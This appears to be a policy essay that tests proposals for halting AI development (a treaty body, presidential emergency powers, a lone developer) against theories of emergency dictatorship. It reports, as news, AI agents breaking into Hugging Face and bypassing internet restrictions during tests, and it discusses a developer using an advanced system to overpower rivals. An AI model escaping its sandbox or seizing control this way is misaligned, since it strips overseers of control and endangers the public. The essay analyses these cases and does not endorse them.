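Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse a system that concentrates chips in a few places and tracks researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world with hardly any public oversight. They also suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

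This reply depends on a scenario they consider unlikely, since they think developers are not on track to align a superintelligence before building one. Their main reason for accepting the risk of authoritarianism must therefore be the risk of extinction. Someone who thinks extinction much less likely would have to weigh the surveillance differently.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a gradual path in which the United States and China would first track their own chips and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Officials would then set up secure channels and exchange information, and only later negotiate limits on training. The proposals do not claim that governments are ready to sign an agreement.

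### A halt by the American president

A president could act sooner than a treaty conference, and The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* argued in 2023 that the law allowed him to. Under its proposal, the president would declare a national emergency and use his war powers to put government-paid directors on the boards of the leading AI companies. The directors would have no vote, but they could read every internal document about AI development and would have some say over whether projects were compatible with national security. Their reports would go to the president and then to Congress, and would help the government decide when to order a pause.

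The order would expire after a year unless the directors identified continuing security concerns and the secretary of defense reviewed them. This limit is about as weak as the yearly renewal under the National Emergencies Act, because the president appoints the directors and the secretary. The president would also need a source of authority beyond the declaration.

The main legal obstacle is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing the steel industry during the Korean War. The New Republic answers that steel mills did not threaten the existence of the state, and that the directors would only gather intelligence, leaving the companies in private hands. That may justify inspecting a company, but it is a much weaker argument for ordering one to stop.

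The article ends by suggesting that a president could ignore the Supreme Court in a true emergency, as Abraham Lincoln defied Chief Justice Roger Taney in 1861. This undoes the article's own safeguards, because a president who may overrule the Court whenever he thinks the danger is great enough can also ignore the one-year limit.

#### Existing statutes and *Learning Resources v. Trump*

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, claimed that the US government could already, with little preparation, make American companies "pace" their most advanced work, that is, slow it without necessarily stopping it. One option it discussed would bar companies from using AI systems less than nine months old for AI research.

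A reader replied in the comments that no law lets anyone do this. The two most likely candidates are the main sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industrial supplies for national defence. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the sanctions law did not authorise Trump's tariffs. The reader takes this as a warning against any new use of an old statute. No president before Trump had used the sanctions law for tariffs, and none has used it to slow a technology.

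The ruling is less damaging to a halt than this suggests, because it left presidents their ordinary sanctions powers. A president might use these to cut off a developer's foreign investors or its purchases of foreign chips. The law's requirement of a foreign threat is a harder problem, because it is hard to describe an American company as one when it trains a system at home with chips it already owns.

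The New Republic had relied on the Defense Production Act because it lets the president demand any product with a military use. But the reader objects that the Act's allocation power exists to make factories produce more in wartime, so a court might well reject an order that data centres do less.

One reader estimates that a lawful rule would take four to six years, including time to pass a statute, set up an agency and consult the public. Courts could then suspend the rule. Another reader answers that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of September 2001. The first estimate seems too pessimistic for a real crisis, but laws passed in a few days are also the most likely to be too broad, as Ackerman feared.

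#### Emergencies that AI itself creates

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein worries about the opposite problem, that presidents will find it too easy to act. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, an October 2025 lecture, Rozenshtein (2025) describes five ways AI could enlarge presidential power, beginning with emergencies. He argues that emergency powers have been limited mainly because emergencies were rare and temporary. AI could give foreign attackers a lasting advantage over defenders, and so give presidents a permanent reason for emergency rule.

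In his example, a foreign state uses AI to attack the American power grid, banks and water supply. Within hours the president invokes the sanctions law, the Defense Production Act and his constitutional powers, and government systems begin to monitor network traffic and financial transactions. The attack is over in 48 hours, but the monitoring stays in place, ready for the next emergency. Eventually the president's own AI systems might judge whether an emergency exists.

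Rozenshtein expects courts to defer to the president in such cases, though he notes exceptions such as *Youngstown*. He cited Trump's tariffs as an example of how far emergency powers had stretched, and the Supreme Court later ruled against the tariffs. The ruling shows that judges will sometimes refuse a president, but doing so is easier in a dispute over import taxes than after an attack on the power grid.

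His lecture is relevant to a halt on AI development, although that is not its subject. A president enforcing a halt would need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for, and the same monitoring could serve other purposes after the halt ended.

### Company pauses and government inaction in 2026

By October 2026, the only pauses in AI development were ones that companies had imposed on themselves. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. In August, OpenAI announced that it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, another agent got around restrictions on internet access, and OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses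 training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI chose when to pause and what the pauses covered, and it will also decide when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter about pacing the frontier, according to a comment on the AI Futures Project's post. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for external evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this commitment.

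Another commenter pointed out the weakness of such promises. METR, which tests AI systems, has had access to Anthropic comparable to an employee's, but Anthropic can withdraw it, whereas bank examiners have a legal right of entry. A company may cooperate until an evaluator's findings would force it to stop training.

The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

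As of 7 October 2026, no government had enforced a general halt. In September, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In MIRI's gradual path, such channels come before any negotiation over limits on training.

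## Whether a halt to AI development could be a temporary mandate

Nobody knows how an actor enforcing a halt would behave, but the proposals are detailed enough to judge by Schmitt's distinction and Rossiter's eleven criteria. The possible holders of the mandate are a treaty body like the one in MIRI's draft agreement, an American president using emergency statutes, and an AI developer or small coalition that uses an advanced system to stop everyone else.

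*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, about ten years later than it would otherwise arrive in the story. The project calls this Plan A. According to Gan's summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040.

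### The three cases and Rossiter's criteria

The verdicts in this table are inferences from the proposals and the existing statutes. Rossiter never considered such a case.

| Criterion | Treaty body | President | Developer acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Necessity | In dispute, but at least two governments have to agree | In dispute, and the president judges | In dispute, and the developer judges |
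| 2. Someone else declares the emergency | Partly: legislatures may ratify, but each member decides when to use force | No | No |
| 3. The end arranged beforehand | No, unlimited duration | On paper, one year | No |
| 4. A basis in law | Yes for members, doubtful for outsiders | Doubtful without a new statute | None |
| 5. No more than the crisis requires | A rule in the text, hard to enforce | Courts can review it | Nobody can enforce it |
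| 6. Nothing permanent | Doubtful, since monitoring could last decades | Possible, though monitoring may outlast the order | Doubtful, since people could rebuild |
| 7. A representative government | Two states decide for all | One elected person decides | No |
| 8. Responsibility afterwards | Weak for the United States and China | Yes, through courts, Congress and elections | Only if a government can still enforce the law |
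| 9. Someone else ends the emergency | No | Rarely, because of the veto | No |
| 10. No powers beyond the crisis | Unclear, with no agreed test of safety | A poor record | Unclear, with no agreed test of safety |
| 11. A return to earlier conditions | Mostly, since states and constitutions survive | Mostly | Unlikely after one company has overpowered the rest |

The first criterion cannot distinguish the three cases, because they all depend on the same disputed estimate of how dangerous AI is. Better drafting could fix some of the other failures; for example, MIRI could add an expiry date, and Congress could pass a law on AI. The second, eighth and ninth criteria matter more, because they show whether anyone else can refuse the holder of the power or punish an abuse.

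The treaty body has an unusual problem with the ninth. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires consensus in the Executive Council to loosen the limits, and the commentary presents this as protection against short-term pressure. The Council has only two members, so either could keep the halt in force for everyone. This is the opposite of Ackerman's escalator, which lets a minority end an emergency.

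The president does best on responsibility, but his power would not extend to foreign companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. In Gan's model, a country that starts six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. The follower at first gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's discoveries, but it has less to copy as it catches up. On either estimate, an American halt could meet all of Rossiter's criteria and still not keep the world safe for long.

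### Who could grant the power

Rome could commission a dictator because it already had consuls and a Senate, but no office has general authority over AI developers in every country. Governments can pool their authority by treaty, and each can then bind the companies on its own territory. A treaty body is therefore commissarial towards its members if it keeps to the treaty's terms.

But MIRI's draft also applies to states that never sign. It denies them AI chips that they could use to develop superintelligence without supervision, and it allows members to attack a state that seems to be building one. MIRI bases the use of force on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Self-defence may justify a strike, but it does not give members a commission, because the state they attack would have granted them no authority.

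The UN Security Council comes closest to being able to grant a worldwide mandate, because its binding decisions apply to every UN member. MIRI's commentary cites the sanctions that the Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after North Korea had left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. This precedent suggests that the Council could have a larger role than MIRI gives it. A Council resolution could authorise the halt and set its limits, which would bind even states that had not joined a halt treaty, under an authority they had accepted by joining the UN. The resolution would need an expiry date, because otherwise any of the five permanent members could prolong the halt by vetoing a later resolution to end it.

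Smaller countries have little say in Plan A either. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a contributor to the scenario, describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in return for a share of the benefits. The scenario puts new Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the other country could easily threaten them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that this treats host countries as convenient geography instead of sovereign states. He expects Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and others to bargain hard because they have leverage. If he is right, getting these countries to cooperate with a worldwide halt might require giving them a real vote.

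Congress can delegate power to a president, but it cannot give him authority over a laboratory in Shanghai. He could pressure foreign developers through sanctions or force, but they would have no more reason to regard him as their agent than to regard any other foreign ruler that way.

A developer that acts alone has no grantor. It could claim to act for humanity, but humanity has no procedure for appointing or dismissing it. At first the developer would be breaking the law, but it would not quite be a sovereign dictator either. Its own country would still have a constitution, and Schmitt's 1926 article in Endnotes holds that only a provisional dictatorship is conceivable while a constitution is in effect. If the developer then submitted to trial, it would resemble Gross's official, who acts illegally and asks the public for approval afterwards. If it used its AI system to keep the police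 away, it would have put itself above every constitution in the world, and Schmitt's category of sovereign dictatorship would fit it much better.

A government could commission the developer in advance, but then the developer would not be acting alone.

### When a halt would be over

The danger of a siege ends when the army leaves, but people would still know how to build AI after a halt. MIRI estimates in its draft that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, and that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Once enforcement stopped, the danger could return as quickly as someone could train a new system.

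How quickly that would be depends partly on the hardware. If governments dismantled the existing chips and the supply chain behind them, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their own plan keeps the chips so that people can keep using current AI systems. They accept that a country that broke the agreement might then move quickly, so a halt that keeps the chips needs closer monitoring.

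Since the knowledge will not disappear, a halt can end safely only when people have learned how to build superintelligence without catastrophe, and nobody can predict when that will happen. It would also be hard to tell when they had succeeded. Finke gives an example from efforts to prevent AI misuse, in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking one system and none found a way to get harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found a way within five days. If a treaty had counted the first result as proof of safety, the halt would have ended too soon.

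The task of the Roman dictator who hammered in a nail against the plague was easier to judge, because he had finished once the nail was in, whether or not the plague stopped. Finke's plan would make the first stage of a halt easier to judge too. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and everyone could see whether it had met that deadline. If the member states could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. If they did agree, meeting the conditions might still take decades.

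A halt could also end because it became too expensive to police. In Gan's model, both countries stop improving their AI but keep building data centres, so their computing power doubles every six months. This shortens the time a cheating country would need to reach the frontier where development stopped. In the main example, the follower would need twelve months when the pause begins but only 5.74 months two years later. The other country then has less time to notice and respond, so it must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. Eventually, monitoring costs one of the countries more than the agreement is worth to it.

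In the example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. At the original monitoring cost, the period rises to 25.5 months if both countries also do safety research that the other can verify.

Gan describes these numbers as a scenario, not estimates of what real countries could do. The general lesson seems more reliable than the dates. The result depends on growing computing power, so a treaty that also limited the supply of new chips should last longer. MIRI's draft tracks new chips but lets companies keep making them.

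### Years of halt and months of emergency

Ackerman's escalator allows an emergency to last for years, but only with overwhelming support. If the first vote came two weeks after the declaration and the rest followed every two months, these are the votes that each halt would need:

| Halt | Length | Votes to continue | Votes needing 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 months | 10 | 7 |
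| The pause in Plan A | 5 years | 30 | 27 |
| Finke's first stage with its extension | 7 years | 42 | 39 |
| A halt under MIRI's draft, if it lasted twenty years | 20 years | 120 | 117 |

The French National Assembly's first extension in 2015 would have passed even if it had required 80 per cent of the vote, but that vote came days after a massacre. Legislators would find it much harder to win 27 such votes in a row over a danger that most people cannot see, while companies complained about the money they were losing.

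Supporters of a halt disagree about how long it should last. MIRI wants an agreement that could continue for decades. Plan A expects a complete stop to break down before then, citing the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, which fell apart after thirty years. *AI 2040* warns that "treaties can't last forever", in a passage quoted by *A short summary of AI 2040*. Astral Codex Ten adds that a country might hide about 1.5 per cent of its chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret programme of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so a very long halt gives cheats enough time.

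Even the shorter plans last far longer than the few months for which Ackerman designed his escalator, so a halt might be better split in two. A government could use emergency powers for the first few months, while it negotiated a treaty and drafted a law. The longer second part would rely on ordinary legislation, which does not need a fresh supermajority every two months. This split is inferred from the lengths of the plans, and Ackerman does not propose it. It has the same drawback as the French law of 2017, since powers that move into ordinary law are hard to remove.

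### What a halt would restore

Most of the existing order could survive a halt. Parliaments would still sit, elections would still take place and people could keep using current AI systems. Compared with a state of siege, a halt would take few rights from most citizens.

Enforcement would still require new institutions. Under MIRI's draft, officials would track researchers and could place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations, and governments would punish banned research. MIRI compares this with controls on nuclear technology, for which international inspectors have visited sites for decades. Those inspections have not overthrown the constitutions of the countries involved, so lasting supervision of one industry need not create a new political order.

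The comparison weakens as more of life depends on AI. Few people handle uranium, but many may soon rely on AI for business, politics and private advice. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises this objection to Plan A, which would give governments physical access to AI use in readable form. By the essay's account, the plan reserves computing power equal to at most 100,000 high-end chips for consumers whose queries are not stored, and allows the equivalent of up to 100 billion for uses without this protection. A Plan A co-author replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share.

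MIRI's draft should be less intrusive, because its inspectors mainly need to know whether chips are training new systems or running old ones. But if a dangerous system eventually needed only a home computer, that advantage would disappear.

A body can monitor AI development permanently without becoming a sovereign dictator. A parliament that ratifies a treaty and passes a monitoring law uses its constitutional powers, and a later parliament can repeal the law. The flooded city's council could likewise ban building on the flood plain permanently. Schmitt's category of sovereign dictatorship applies when someone imposes the new arrangement on people whose institutions never accepted it, or prevents their institutions from undoing it. MIRI's draft comes close to this because its withdrawal terms leave a departing state open to attack.

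Plan A goes further and ends by founding a new order. Around 2040, once people are very certain that AI systems are aligned, they hand AI what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Human leaders would still make day-to-day policy, but an AI system would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Many people might prefer that to the present arrangement, but a body that held emergency power to bring it about would be replacing the existing order rather than restoring it. It would also need far more authority than a mandate to pause research would give it.

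Supporters of a halt would not want to restore the exact earlier situation either, since companies were then racing each other. As with Germany in 1932, the more reasonable aim is to return the decision to institutions that can refuse whoever holds the emergency power, even if some rules have changed.

### Who could obstruct the holder

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would be able to check each other, much as Rome's two consuls could veto each other. Each country would receive everything the technical body learned. MIRI also suggests that each could install switches in the other's chip clusters that would let it shut them down permanently.

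The corresponding idea in Plan A is "mutually assured compute destruction". If the agreement collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese data centres in Canada, and China would destroy its own equipment before they could use it. The same would happen to the American data centres in Mongolia.

In the comments under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critic argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a launch, whereas no comparable signal shows that an AI project has become dangerous, and a panel of experts might disagree about it for months. According to the essay, the plan also lacks a procedure for settling disputes before they escalate. In one episode, the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other. The author who replied says this loose arrangement is better than none and invites the critic to propose a better one. That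 may be fair, but a country will rarely object if its only way to do so is to wreck much of its own economy.

The larger problem is that the superpowers would protect themselves against each other, but nobody would protect everyone else from them. Another commenter on the essay argued that any plan that avoids concentrating power could be changed slightly to give that power to the people carrying it out, and that they would always have reason to prefer the changed version. This goes too far, since governments sometimes accept limits on themselves, but it is a good reason to want a counter-power outside the Executive Council. Rome had one in the tribunes, who answered to ordinary citizens rather than to the consuls.

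Plan A tries to address this concern. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would spread power across more companies and countries. That would make it harder for a government to control every advanced system. But the treaty body would also have more places to inspect, because more companies would have to keep to the limits.

A president who enforced a halt would face courts, Congress and voters, and would depend on people who could refuse to help him. *Liberty by Design* points out that employees may refuse unethical tasks and that most soldiers would not fire on civilians. An automated government or army would lack this restraint. Rozenshtein thinks that presidents have never fully controlled the federal bureaucracy because millions of people make its decisions, and that AI could apply a president's preferences to all of those decisions.

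A halt might therefore protect some counter-powers by stopping AI before it could replace the people who would refuse. This is an inference from their arguments, and Rozenshtein's lecture suggests that the protection would be limited. He thinks AI systems are already capable enough for the changes he fears, or will be within a few years, and most proposals for a halt would leave existing systems in use.

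Obstruction is least likely if one developer imposes the halt alone, because an actor able to stop every rival, including states with armies, could probably also resist arrest. Even if the developer destroyed the world's AI chips once and then surrendered, factories could make more chips, so the halt would last only if somebody remained able to destroy those too. Until the developer surrendered, its own staff might be the only people able to obstruct it.

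### Preserving a choice or taking it over

The best argument that a halt is commissarial is that it would defend all existing political orders. Scher and colleagues fear that superintelligence would lead to human extinction or give a handful of people unrivalled power. Either outcome could end constitutional government without anyone voting for it. On this view, it is the AI companies that are about to found a new order. Governments can also reverse a mistaken halt, unlike an extinction.

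A public statement from late 2025, which Scher and colleagues cite, supports this reading. Its tens of thousands of signatories asked for a ban on superintelligence only until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A halt on those terms would still let the public decide later whether to allow superintelligence.

Delay does harm that no later decision can repair, such as the deaths of people whose diseases better AI would have cured. Astral Codex Ten warns that even limited efforts to stop technology have led to preventable poverty and death. Still, a late cure can help everyone alive when it arrives, so a long delay leaves humanity with more options than extinction would.

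The opposing argument is that the revolutionary party in Schmitt's Endnotes article makes much the same promise, and decides for itself when the people are free to choose. An actor enforcing a halt would say that humanity does not yet have the knowledge or institutions to choose safely, and would offer to keep the choice open until it does. The actor could treat every demand to resume development as evidence that people still did not understand the danger. It would also claim to act for future generations, who cannot object. This comparison is an inference from Schmitt's definition, since he was writing about revolutions, not technology.

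Which argument is right depends on whether people could lift the halt against the advice of whoever holds the mandate. If they are permitted only one answer, their choice has not been preserved. If the parliaments of a treaty's members could together end it, their citizens would keep the choice, including the freedom to make a bad one. A lone developer would take the choice away from everyone, even if it had good reasons.

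MIRI's draft falls between these two. Each country would keep its elections and courts, and its own laws on nearly every subject, but a country whose voters wanted to resume AI development would risk attack if it did so. Supporters can reasonably answer that no country's voters have a right to risk everyone else's lives. This is a strong reason for countries to decide jointly, but it does not justify two governments deciding for all the others.

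### Terms that would make the mandate more commissarial

The treaty body needs the fewest changes, since it begins with the consent of at least some states:

- Emergency limits last a few months, while national legislatures decide whether to ratify the treaty.
- A Security Council resolution with an expiry date covers states that do not sign.
- The halt lapses after five years unless the members agree on conditions for ending it or vote for a short extension.
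- States without advanced AI get a vote on lifting the halt.
- A state that has used force takes no part in judging whether it was justified.
- Inspectors may use what they learn only to enforce the limits on AI.

The United States and China would probably resist the two changes to voting most strongly. A compromise would let the two superpowers run the halt but allow a large majority of the other members to end it. The superpowers would then risk losing a necessary halt because other states misjudged the danger or wanted a share of the profits.

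If a president is to halt AI development, the most important condition is a specific law from Congress. The law should say which kinds of development the president may stop, and the power should lapse unless Congress votes to renew it. At present, an emergency continues unless Congress manages to end it. Inspectors would have a legal right to enter AI companies and would report to both Congress and the president. When the halt ended, the government would have to dismantle the monitoring as well as withdraw the order. The president would still need a treaty to cover developers abroad.

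A developer can do the least to improve its position, because it cannot grant itself a commission. It could show governments what its system can do and ask them to act, as Critch suggests. If it believed there was no time for that, it could choose a measure that others could reverse, such as disabling chips instead of burning them. It would then have to announce what it had done, hand its system to a public body and stand trial. A legislature might approve the act afterwards, and any further halt would then rest on that legislature's authority. But the developer would have to trust governments to continue the halt, and the usual argument for acting alone is that governments will not act in time.
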